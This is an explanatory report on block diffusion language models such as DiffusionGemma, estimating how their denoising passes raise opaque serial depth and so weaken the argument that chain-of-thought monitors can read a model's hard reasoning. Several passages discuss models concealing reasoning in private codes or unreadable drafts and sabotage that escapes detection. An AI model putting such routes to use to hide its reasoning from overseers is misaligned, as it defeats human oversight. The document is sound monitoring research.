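# Serial depth in block diffusion language models

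## What are block diffusion models, and why might a model have to write out its reasoning?

A block diffusion language model writes text in fixed-length blocks from left to right, filling in each block by revising all its positions together over several rounds. It combines features of autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and diffusion models that refine an entire text at once. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in a computation that must happen one after another. Some AI safety researchers argue that a conventional autoregressive model has limited serial depth between one written token and the next, so on hard problems it has to do some of its reasoning in text that people can read. Block diffusion changes the serial depth between one piece of finished text and the next.

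### Token by token, all at once, or in blocks

The models in this report are transformers, which are stacks of L layers that process a vector for each position in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use the vectors at other positions. A forward pass is one run from the first layer to the last. At the end, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position that needs filling. A sampler then picks tokens according to those probabilities.

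An autoregressive model makes one forward pass per token. Its log-probability for a text of N tokens is a sum with one term per token:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xⁱ | x¹, …, xⁱ⁻¹)

Each term conditions on all the tokens to its left. Writing N tokens takes N passes, and the sampler never changes a token once it has picked it. Modern language models still mostly work this way (Dieleman, *Continuous diffusion language models*, 2026).

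A diffusion language model is trained to predict the original tokens of real text that a fixed procedure has corrupted by a known amount. To generate text, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch that works on whole sequences. Its response starts as a row of blanks. In each pass, the network predicts every blank at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest, usually those with the lowest confidence. The next pass starts from the result. With four equal steps, each pass permanently fills in about a quarter of the response.

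Keeping all the predictions from the first pass can produce inconsistent text, because the sampler draws each position separately. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives both "she sells" and "they sell" high probability but ends up with "she sell", where each word is plausible by itself. Using several passes lets later choices depend on earlier ones.

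Whole-sequence diffusion has practical drawbacks. The output length must be set in advance. Every position also attends to every other, so a change anywhere can alter the computation everywhere. The model therefore cannot reuse its KV cache, the stored attention keys and values that let an autoregressive model avoid reprocessing earlier tokens at every step.

Block diffusion removes both restrictions. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, cut the text into K blocks of C tokens each and wrote the log-probability as a sum over blocks:

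log p(x) = Σ_b log p(xᵇ | x¹, …, xᵇ⁻¹)

Here xᵇ is a whole block, and b runs from 1 to K. The formula has the same form as the autoregressive one, which is why people also call these models semi-autoregressive. Within each term, however, a diffusion process conditioned on the earlier blocks produces all C tokens together. If C equals the length of the text, there is one block and the model is an ordinary diffusion model. If C is 1, the training objective equals the autoregressive one in expectation.

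In practice, that last equivalence did not hold at first. On a standard corpus, Arriola and colleagues' model with one-token blocks had a perplexity of about 25.6, against 22.9 for the autoregressive model (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text). They traced the gap to noisy gradients, which arose because random masking left the model only about half the tokens in each batch to learn from. When they masked every token, the perplexities matched.

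### Two kinds of noise

Text has no obvious counterpart to the static that image models start from, so designers have to choose one. Masked noise, which LLaDA uses, replaces each token with a special blank with probability t at noise level t, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Random-token noise, also called uniform-state or multinomial noise, instead replaces tokens with ones drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. At full noise, masking leaves a row of blanks, while random-token noise leaves a row of unrelated tokens.

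Blanks mark the positions that still need filling, whereas a network trained with random tokens must infer which tokens are wrong, and any of them might be. Standard masked diffusion never changes a token once the sampler has filled it in, because the model sees no wrong tokens in training and so doesn't learn to correct them. Designers can allow corrections by having the sampler blank some of the filled positions again. Random-token models routinely revise tokens without this step. Kuleshov and colleagues report that masked models typically train faster and reach better perplexity, while random-token models' ability to correct errors helps them sample faster.

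The choice also matters for studying reasoning, because it determines whether a word can influence the final text without appearing in it. Under plain masking, a word that the sampler accepts into a draft stays in the finished text, so each draft is the final text with some words missing. Under random-token noise, a word can appear in one draft, influence the next pass and then disappear. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight block diffusion model from Google, uses random-token noise. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that a token accepted early in a block can be revised until the block is complete, after which it is frozen.

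### How a block gets written

*BlockGen* (2026) describes attention in a block diffusion model as bidirectional within a block and causal across blocks. A position in block 3 can attend to all of blocks 1, 2 and 3, but not to block 4. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (2026) describes a stricter variant, in which only the block being generated has bidirectional attention. Once a block is finished, each of its tokens attends only to the tokens before it, as in an ordinary left-to-right model. DiffusionGemma also works this way.

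Suppose the sentence "The keys on the table are not mine" is split into one token per word and four tokens per block. The table shows an invented but typical run under each kind of noise, with □ for a blank.

| Stage | Masked noise | Random-token noise |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, start | □ □ □ □ | lamp seven blue of |
| After pass 1 | The □ □ the | The key plum the |
| After pass 2 | The keys □ the | The keys in the |
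| After pass 3 | The keys on the | The keys on the |
| Block 2, start | □ □ □ □ | run paper oh green |
| After pass 4 | table □ □ mine | table is six mine |
| After pass 5 | table are not mine | table are not mine |

The loop behind it goes as follows.

1. The sampler fills the new block with noise.
2. The network makes one forward pass over the block, attending to the block itself and to the stored keys and values of all earlier text. It outputs probabilities for all four positions.
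3. The sampler accepts some tokens and leaves or makes the others noisy. Steps 2 and 3 together are one denoising step.
4. The loop returns to step 2 until the block is complete or the steps run out.
5. The finished block goes through the network once more, to produce the keys and values that later blocks will use, and the next block begins.

Block 2 can use "are" because the finished text already contains "keys". If block 2 had needed a singular noun instead, the model could not have gone back to change block 1, although the random-token run could change "key" to "keys" while it was still working on that block.

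The network must learn both to denoise a block and to use clean blocks as context, so in training every block appears once as a noisy target and once as clean context for the blocks after it. Arriola and colleagues join a noisy copy of the text to a clean copy and process both in a single pass, which doubles the number of tokens. The attention pattern lets each noisy block attend to itself and to the clean versions of earlier blocks.

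### Trained on blocks, or only decoded in blocks

Some models that write in blocks were not trained to do so. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on full sequences, with attention in both directions across the whole text, and offered block-by-block generation as an option during sampling. Using this option changes only the order in which the sampler fills in positions, not the network itself.

Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *When to Commit?*, describe a mismatch between training and block-by-block decoding. During training, the model can use later words to predict a token in the middle of a text. During decoding, the sampler usually commits a block before the words after it exist. Placing a boundary every 32 tokens can also split a number across two blocks. They propose comparing the model's predictions for a candidate block with and without access to the draft text that follows, and placing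 the boundary where that text makes little difference.

The distinction also matters for serial depth. A model with the block attention pattern never recomputes its finished text when it writes later blocks, so both the text and its internal state stay fixed. In LLaDA, the finished words stay the same, but the vectors behind them can change at every pass as later positions fill in. A finding about information flow in one type of model may therefore not hold for the other, even if both generate text 32 tokens at a time.

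### Where the approach stands in 2026

Nearly all large diffusion language models now use blocks, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the usual block length at 4 to 32 tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion uses 32, Nemotron-TwoTower uses 16, and SDAR and FLARE use 4. Models with shorter blocks need less compute to train. An earlier study found that a diffusion model needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Using newer scoring and training methods, Wang, He and colleagues measured a multiple of 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4.

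DiffusionGemma's block, which its developers call a canvas, is 256 tokens long, much larger than the other models' blocks. This is probably because of hardware, since a graphics processor serving one user spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and has arithmetic capacity to spare. Wang and colleagues estimate that the common H100 processor reaches its arithmetic limit when the number of simultaneous users times the block size is around 300. That means blocks of about 32 tokens for 8 users, 8 tokens for 32 users, and roughly 256 tokens for a single user. In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's launch announcement of 10 June, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) name the case of a single user at a local machine. They say the model can generate text up to four times as fast as token-by-token generation, but warn that the gain shrinks in busy cloud services, where the model can cost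 more to run.

Google DeepMind made the model by converting Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The first stage fine-tuned it to denoise 256-token blocks. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to finish in fewer steps, and raised the output from about 5 tokens per forward pass to nearly 20. The whole conversion used less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original.

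The number of denoising steps T varies from block to block. At each step the sampler ranks positions by the entropy (uncertainty) of their predictions and accepts the most certain ones until their combined entropy reaches a small budget. It then replaces the rest with fresh random tokens. A block is finished when average uncertainty is very low and two successive passes give the same most likely text, or after 48 steps. The average is about 12 steps, but code takes fewer than ordinary prose, and harder coding problems take more than easy ones. With one more pass to store the block, 256 tokens take about 13 passes, which matches the reported figure of around 20 tokens per pass. Speculative decoding, the main rival technique, uses a small model to draft tokens for a large one to check, and yields three to six tokens per pass. On one H100, DiffusionGemma produces about 1,500 tokens per second.

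DiffusionGemma loses some quality compared with standard Gemma 4. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag call it experimental and recommend standard Gemma 4 wherever quality comes first. The same weights can still write token by token, which makes the model unusually convenient for comparing the two ways of writing. In that mode, it scores between DiffusionGemma's normal performance and the original Gemma 4. It also still has Gemma's thinking mode, in which it writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the readability of that trace matters in practice.

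Other methods may overtake block diffusion for fast generation. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presents Uno, which keeps an autoregressive model's distribution over text and adds a small set of diffusion weights only to draw several tokens from it at once. The 8-billion-parameter version beat both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and long-context reasoning. Dieleman sees a comeback for diffusion on continuous vectors, which work on discrete tokens had largely displaced.

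### The argument that hard reasoning must be written out

Some work is mostly parallel, meaning that it goes faster when more people share it. One person adding up a bill with 64 prices needs 63 additions, one after another. With 32 people, each can add a pair of prices, then 16 of them can add pairs of the results, and so on until the total is ready after six rounds. Other work is mostly serial, such as squaring a twenty-digit number, keeping the middle twenty digits, and repeating this on the result until it has been done 64 times. Helpers can share the multiplication within a round, but nobody can start the second squaring before the first is done, and no general trick is known for skipping ahead.

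Each layer in a forward pass can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and there are only L of them. A wider network can do more arithmetic in each layer, but it doesn't have more layers. One pass might be enough to add up the bill. It probably wouldn't be enough for 64 successive squarings if each took at least one layer and the network had fewer than 64 layers.

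Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, built a safety argument on this limit, focusing on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In an autoregressive transformer, layer 20 computes its vector at each position from layer 19's vectors at that position and earlier ones, which were computed from layer 18's, and so on. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each such move also goes up a layer, and information can't move back down inside the network. A chain of operations inside the network therefore ends after L layers, however long the text is. To continue, the model has to turn the result into a token at the top layer and feed it back into the first layer as part of the next pass's input. The chain of thought is, in their words, "the only way that information can flow down from later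 to earlier layers".

A model must therefore use its written text as working memory when a problem has more serial steps than its layers can hold. Korbak and colleagues add two premises to make this useful for safety. The first is that the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, require long planning. The second is that people can read the text. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a model could in principle use words in a private code. Korbak and colleagues base the second premise on pretraining, which leaves models with a strong habit of using language roughly as people do. If both premises hold, a monitor that reads the chain of thought should have evidence to find in the most dangerous cases.

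The argument applies only to reasoning a model must write out, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from reasoning it merely tends to write out. Models often write out reasoning they could have done internally. This helps a monitor, but the habit could fade under training pressure or give way to deliberate concealment. Necessity is more reliable, but it shows only that some of the reasoning on a hard task passes through text. An incriminating part could stay inside the network while the written part looks harmless. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning, and a model that can do more within a single pass has to write less.

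That boundary appears to have moved already. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites recent frontier models' growing ability to solve problems without any chain of thought as a reason to doubt the future of monitoring. It also finds that training a model directly for informative reasoning text makes monitoring work better, including on models where it had degraded. This is encouraging about models' propensity to write out their reasoning, but it doesn't change the argument about necessity, because training a model to write down more of its reasoning doesn't by itself remove its ability to do without writing.

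Korbak and colleagues expected new architectures to be one of the threats to their argument, such as models that reason in continuous vectors and might not need to put any thoughts into words. Block diffusion is a less clear case. After each denoising step, the draft goes back into the first layer at the same positions and the next pass builds on it, so information returns from the top of the network to the bottom several times before the model finishes the block. DiffusionGemma also passes back a self-conditioning signal with the draft, which is a vector computed from the previous step's probabilities.

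An autoregressive model adds a permanent token after every pass, whereas DiffusionGemma makes about twelve passes, and sometimes 48, before making any token permanent. Readers normally see only the final draft, although the earlier drafts also consist of tokens, and anyone who logged them could try to read them. How much reasoning can a model complete in those passes without leaving any of it in the finished block?

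## How does serial computation divide between blocks and denoising steps?

A response of K blocks, each refined over T denoising steps, takes about K × T forward passes in sequence. The longest stretch without readable text is one pass if people can read every draft, but T passes if they can read only finished blocks. For DiffusionGemma, the estimated depth of that stretch is 1.1 times that of the standard Gemma 4 model in the first case and 28.6 times in the second.

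### Defining serial depth

Layer count is an ambiguous measure of a network's depth because people can reasonably disagree about what a layer is. Normalisation could count as a layer or as part of one, and an attention layer contains more successive operations than a plain linear layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory that depends on the function a network computes, not on how its designers divide it up.

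A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations called gates. Each wire carries one number of fixed precision from gate to gate, and the wires never form a loop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate:

- operations on two numbers for which the grouping of terms doesn't matter, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two
- functions of a single number, made up of one or more pieces that each equal a power series, such as the exponential or a function that turns negative numbers into zero

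The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. With a separate processor for every gate, the running time would be proportional to the depth. Since each gate takes at most two numbers, adding n numbers requires a tree with log₂ n levels, rounded up, so adding 64 numbers takes six levels.

Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

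Depth(f) = min over circuits G of (length of the longest path in G)

Here G ranges over the circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this size limit, G could be a table listing the output for every possible input. Such a table can compute any function at a depth roughly equal to the count of input numbers, but its size grows exponentially with that count. The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because they have far more input numbers than successive operations.

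To cover a whole response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join copies of the network into one large circuit, in which the outputs of each pass feed the inputs of the next. They then mark some points in the circuit as readable nodes, always including the prompt and the final output. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest calculation that runs from readable nodes to another readable node without passing through any others in between.

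In an autoregressive model, every path from one pass to the next goes through a written token. If those tokens are readable, the opaque serial depth of a 10,000-token response is the depth of its deepest single pass. This is the last pass, because it attends to the longest context.

A readable node interrupts only the paths that go through it. Suppose a model passes both a word and an unreadable vector from one step to the next. The path through the word ends at the word, but the path through the vector continues, so the serial depth is as high as if the word were unreadable too. DiffusionGemma's drafts can therefore reduce the serial depth only if its self-conditioning vectors are also readable.

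### From a nine-step network to Gemma 3

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code describes one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm starts at a readable node and follows every path from it, stopping at the next readable node. It adds up the depth of the operations along each path and keeps the largest total. Repeating this from every readable node gives the bound.

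A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output illustrates the count. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Successive operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
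| Total | | 9 |

Depth grows more slowly with width than with the number of layers. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the total only from 9 to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more level. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13.

The same method can be applied by hand to Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model with 26 layers and activation vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole context of N tokens, and each has a depth of 151 + 2·log₂ N, or 181 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token adds 19, the final normalisation 17 and the output calculation 12. The total depth is 4,370 + 8·log₂ N, or 4,490 at the maximum context length.

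Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates the bound from a network's code. The table gives both sets of figures for the Gemma 3 family, with each model at its maximum context length.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

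The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context adds 8 to 20 operations to totals in the thousands. Making an ordinary transformer larger or giving it a longer context therefore does little to weaken the argument that it has to write out long reasoning.

The program's bounds are about 28% higher because it misses ways to reduce the depth. For example, a neuron with six inputs multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. The program follows the code as written and counts these as separate steps, with a total depth of 5. Including the constant as a seventh term in the sum reduces the depth to 4.

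### Counting passes in a block model

The same rules apply to a block model. *SAID* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, states that a block usually runs through all its denoising steps before the next block begins. The number of sequential denoising passes is therefore the sum of the steps taken on each block, or K × T if each of the K blocks takes T steps. Models that store each finished block with a separate pass need another K − 1 passes.

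The longest unreadable run depends on which nodes count as readable:

- **Every draft is readable.** The run is one pass, because each draft comes from a single pass over the previous draft and the finished text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the count for text diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps.
- **Only finished text is readable.** The run is T passes. It starts from the prompt and the finished blocks, continues through all the drafts of the current block and ends when that block is final.
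- **Nothing is readable before the end.** The run is K × T passes. This would apply if, for instance, the finished blocks carried reasoning in a private code, and whether anything like it can arise in practice is a separate question.

The pass that stores a finished block doesn't add to the run's serial depth in layers. In the next block's first denoising step, each layer reads vectors stored by the matching layer, so a path that starts in the storing pass and crosses into the new block still passes through only L layers before it reaches the first new draft.

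At one extreme, C = 1 and the model is in effect autoregressive. One pass fills each block, so T = 1 and K is the number of tokens. The unreadable run is one pass if the text is readable, and covers every pass if none of it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same result for models that reason in continuous vectors, multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of reasoning steps.

At the other extreme, C is the length of the whole output and K = 1. All of the text is finished at the same time, so the unreadable run lasts for all T passes unless the drafts are readable.

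The table below gives the counts for a 2,048-token response, excluding storing passes. The second and third rows show DiffusionGemma at its step limit and in ordinary use.

| Way of writing | Total passes in sequence | Longest run if drafts are readable | Longest run if only finished text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 2,048 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 blocks of 256, 48 steps each | 384 | 1 | 48 |
| 8 blocks of 256, 12 to 16 steps each | 96 to 128 | 1 | 12 to 16 |
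| 1 block of 2,048, 48 steps | 48 | 1 | 48 |

Writing in blocks cuts the number of sequential passes per token from one to T/C, which is 0.19 at DiffusionGemma's limit of 48 steps and about 0.05 in ordinary use. It also raises the number of sequential passes between one piece of finished text and the next from one to T. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma wrote an average of 6,445 tokens with its thinking mode on and needed about 391 passes, including the storing passes. Writing token by token would have taken 6,445 passes.

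For a task that needs 200 passes in sequence, an autoregressive model has to write at least 200 tokens, one per pass. A block model that takes 12 steps per 256-token block needs 17 blocks, or 4,352 tokens. It produces more text, but that text becomes final at only 17 points, each after 12 passes. A reader who sees only finished text gets 256 tokens at a time and has to work out from them what happened during those passes.

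If the finished text were unreadable too, an autoregressive model could do more hidden serial computation than DiffusionGemma, with 2,048 sequential passes in a 2,048-token response against at most 384. Block diffusion allows more hidden serial reasoning only when the finished text is readable and the drafts are not.

Some newer designs start the next block before the current one is finished, so the total number of passes can fall below K × T. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), one forward pass processes both blocks, and the current block never attends to the next. If the next block can attend to the current block's draft, a chain of operations could also cross the block boundary before any of the text is final, and the limit of T passes between pieces of finished text would no longer hold.

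### DiffusionGemma's estimated depth

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program to DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 models, all with a context of 256,000 tokens. They treated the prompt and the finished text as readable and calculated DiffusionGemma's depth twice. One calculation assumed that everything passed between denoising steps was readable, so only one step counted. The other assumed that none of it was readable, so it counted 48 steps, the maximum.

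| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | L · (log N + log D) |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | L · (log N + log D) |
| DiffusionGemma, steps readable | 23,571 | L · (log N + log D + log C) |
| DiffusionGemma, steps unreadable | 608,016 | T · L · (log N + log D + log C) |

DiffusionGemma's serial depth is 1.1 times that of its parent model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, if the denoising steps are readable, and 28.6 times if they are not.

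The formulas in the last column omit constant factors, but they show where the depth comes from. Each of the L layers sums over the D entries of an activation vector and over the N tokens of context, and each sum needs a tree whose height is the logarithm of the number of terms. Attention across the block adds log C. DiffusionGemma has 30 layers and activation vectors of 2,816 numbers, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). The base-2 logarithms are about 18 for the context, 12 for the width and 8 for the block, whereas T multiplies the whole expression by up to 48. Making blocks longer adds little depth unless the model also takes more steps to fill them.

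The two DiffusionGemma bounds differ only in the number of steps, so they also give an estimate for values in between. The difference between them is 584,445, and dividing this by the 47 additional steps gives 12,435 per step. This suggests the formula

depth ≈ 11,136 + 12,435 × T

The formula is an inference from Engels and colleagues' totals, and they don't report it themselves. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit alone is weak evidence. A better reason to expect a straight line is that the model repeats the same calculation at every step. The slope is also an exact whole number, which would happen by chance only about once in 47 times.

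At 12 steps the formula gives a depth of about 160,000, or 7.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. At 16 steps it gives about 210,000, or 9.9 times. Engels and colleagues similarly say that the usual depth may be about a third of the figure for 48 steps.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

The argument that hard reasoning must be written out depends on what a model cannot do internally, so an upper bound is useful for it. A low bound rules out long unwritten calculations. DiffusionGemma's bound of 608,016 is too high to rule them out, but it doesn't show that the model does any. The ratio of 28.6 is even weaker evidence because it divides one upper bound by another, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

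The largest known distortion comes from a sorting operation. Gemma 4 26B A4B and DiffusionGemma are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The code sorts the tokens by expert, processes each expert's tokens as a batch and then restores the original order. Sorting takes many successive comparisons, and the program counts them all. Engels and colleagues point out that the sort is there only for efficiency. A shallower circuit could leave it out without changing the result. They omitted the sort from their formulas, but it remains in all the numerical bounds for these two models.

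This explains why the 26B model appears deeper than Gemma 4 31B, which is larger but has no experts to sort for. A rough comparison suggests that the effect is large. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B is about 708 operations per layer over 30 layers, while the same program gives about 240 per layer for Gemma 3 27B. The designs differ in other ways, but sorting probably accounts for most of the gap.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested the opposite, that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower. Their program gave a depth of 4,096 for a simple mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their test model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, whereas Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and they measured it at 128,000 tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of using experts from the effects of layer count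 and context length.

Sorting probably also distorts the ratio between DiffusionGemma and Gemma. Each additional denoising step adds only 59% of the depth of a Gemma pass, even though it goes through the same number of layers. This is probably because the calculation for Gemma sorts all 256,000 tokens of context, while a denoising step sorts only the 256 tokens in the block. This would also explain the constant of 11,136 in the formula, since the longest path to the first draft can pass through the layers that encode the context, where the sort is much larger. Without the sorting, each step should be about as deep as one Gemma pass. The ratio would then be close to T, or about 12 to 16 in ordinary use and 48 at the limit. If this is right, the estimate of 7.6 to 9.9 is too low.

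The measured depth also depends on the choice of gates. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival version of the measure, in which each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. It bounds the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found by hand.

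Part of the reduction comes from more powerful gates, which can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU in one operation. Part comes from arranging the circuit better. Two of Gemma's 16-bit activations fit on one wire, and much of the normalisation can run alongside other calculations. Together, these changes reduce the depth of a layer with a 512-token window from 169 operations to 73. Depths are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules.

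DiffusionGemma's large depth doesn't depend on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, though. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues approximate the depth of a pass as

L · (4·log₂ D + log₂ N + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Putting in DiffusionGemma's dimensions gives roughly 2,500. This is only a rough figure, because the formula assumes a conventional network without experts. If nothing between the steps is readable, 12 steps would come to about 30,000 and 48 steps to about 120,000. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with an ordinary chain of thought above 17,000.

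They also apply a stricter test of readability. A node's outputs must get their meaning from pretraining on human-understandable material, and developers must not later expand the range of outputs or turn them into a different kind of data. On this test, LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model that passes only tokens between steps, have the depth of a single pass. DiffusionGemma counts as deep because of its self-conditioning vectors. The test considers only how developers built and trained a model, whether or not anyone has managed to read its vectors. Engels and colleagues tried to answer that second question by experiment.

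Neither version of the measure accounts for how much an operation could contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, has 61 layers, each of which twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, these operations add 12,200 to the model's depth, more than six times their bound for the whole of Gemma 3 1B. Yet each operation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could hardly do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. A denoising step, by contrast, runs the entire network again, including all its learned parameters. Multiplying the depth by T therefore reflects a real increase in what the model could compute, even if the exact totals mean little.

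### How adaptive stopping changes the depth

DiffusionGemma's stopping rule requires two successive passes to agree, so a block takes at least two steps. When this rule ends denoising, the last pass only reproduces the text from the pass before it, so the content of a 12-step block depends on at most 11 passes.

Google DeepMind reports the average number of steps on 15 benchmarks. With thinking mode off, the average ranges from 7.5 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) to 18.5 on Codeforces (competitive programming problems). The next table applies the formula above to these and other values. Because the formula includes the distortion from sorting, the results are most useful for comparison with one another.

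| Setting | Steps | Estimated depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no thinking | 7.5 | 104,000 | 4.9 |
| Usual range | 12 to 16 | 160,000 to 210,000 | 7.6 to 9.9 |
| Codeforces, no thinking | 18.5 | 241,000 | 11.4 |
| Sudoku, before fine-tuning | 40.65 | 517,000 | 24.3 |
| Default limit | 48 | 608,000 | 28.6 |
| Limit raised to 96 | 96 | 1,205,000 | 56.7 |

These averages understate the depth of many individual responses. Opaque serial depth is a maximum, so the block that takes the most steps determines the depth of the whole response. A response of 25 blocks could average 12 steps per block and still contain one block that took 40. For systems whose depth varies, Sheffield and colleagues think the maximum depth used in practice is the most important figure to track, though they also consider the distribution informative.

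Adaptive stopping tends to give harder problems more denoising steps, which weakens the argument that hard reasoning must be written out. An autoregressive model can do more sequential computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens, whereas DiffusionGemma can also run more denoising steps on the same 256 tokens.

However, more steps don't necessarily mean more successful reasoning. On Sudoku puzzles, the original model averaged 40.65 steps per block and solved none. It took that many steps because its predictions stayed uncertain, not because it was getting closer to an answer. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it averaged 10.72 steps and solved 84.4%.

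A low number of steps can also be misleading. Before the reinforcement learning stage, DiffusionGemma often repeated the same tokens when limited to 48 steps. The repetition made its predictions very certain, which triggered the stopping rule early.

Training for speed also reduces serial depth within a block. The speed-up from DiffusionGemma's second training stage corresponds to a fall from roughly 50 passes per block to 13. Developers who want fast models therefore have a commercial reason to shorten the unreadable run of passes, whatever they think about monitoring.

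The weights don't fix the limit, though, so anyone running the model can raise it. The replication study *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* increased it from 48 steps to 96, doubling the number of passes available before a block must be final. The study also made other changes that made the sampler more cautious.

It is less clear whether the model can make good use of many denoising steps. Google DeepMind switched off adaptive stopping and varied the number of steps on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Before reinforcement learning, scores kept improving up to 192 steps, when the model was settling little more than one token per pass. The final model's scores rose steadily up to 48 steps and little after that. Both benchmarks allow answers that run over many blocks, so the result doesn't show how much sequential reasoning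 the model can fit into a single block.

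## What problems can be solved inside a single block?

If the number of denoising steps is fixed, a single block can solve only problems whose required serial depth does not grow with the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow with the problem, the problems a block can solve depend on the kind of diffusion. Steps that move continuous values smoothly towards an answer may add almost no serial depth, whereas steps that rewrite tokens or pass on a self-conditioning vector can add a great deal.

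### TC0, NC and P

The depth estimates for DiffusionGemma count the operations in one network at one context length. Complexity theorists instead study how the depth that a problem requires grows with n, the length of its input. They use circuits of simple logic gates, and they let the number of gates grow no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Three classes of problem matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Multiplying two n-digit numbers is an example. Longer numbers need more gates, but not more layers of gates.
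- NC contains the problems for which the depth grows only as a power of log n. An example is working out the combined effect of n shuffles of five cards. Helpers can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, even if each operation has to wait for the one before. An example is the circuit value problem, in which the input describes a circuit and the values fed into it, and the task is to find its output. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

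Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers believe all three are different, but nobody has proved it. The card problem is among the hardest problems in NC1, the part of NC where depth is proportional to log n. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Gates in a TC0 circuit can take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A sum over the whole context therefore has a fixed depth, and so does a forward pass. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can solve every problem in P. The written tokens hold the state of a simulated computer, and each pass carries out its next operation.

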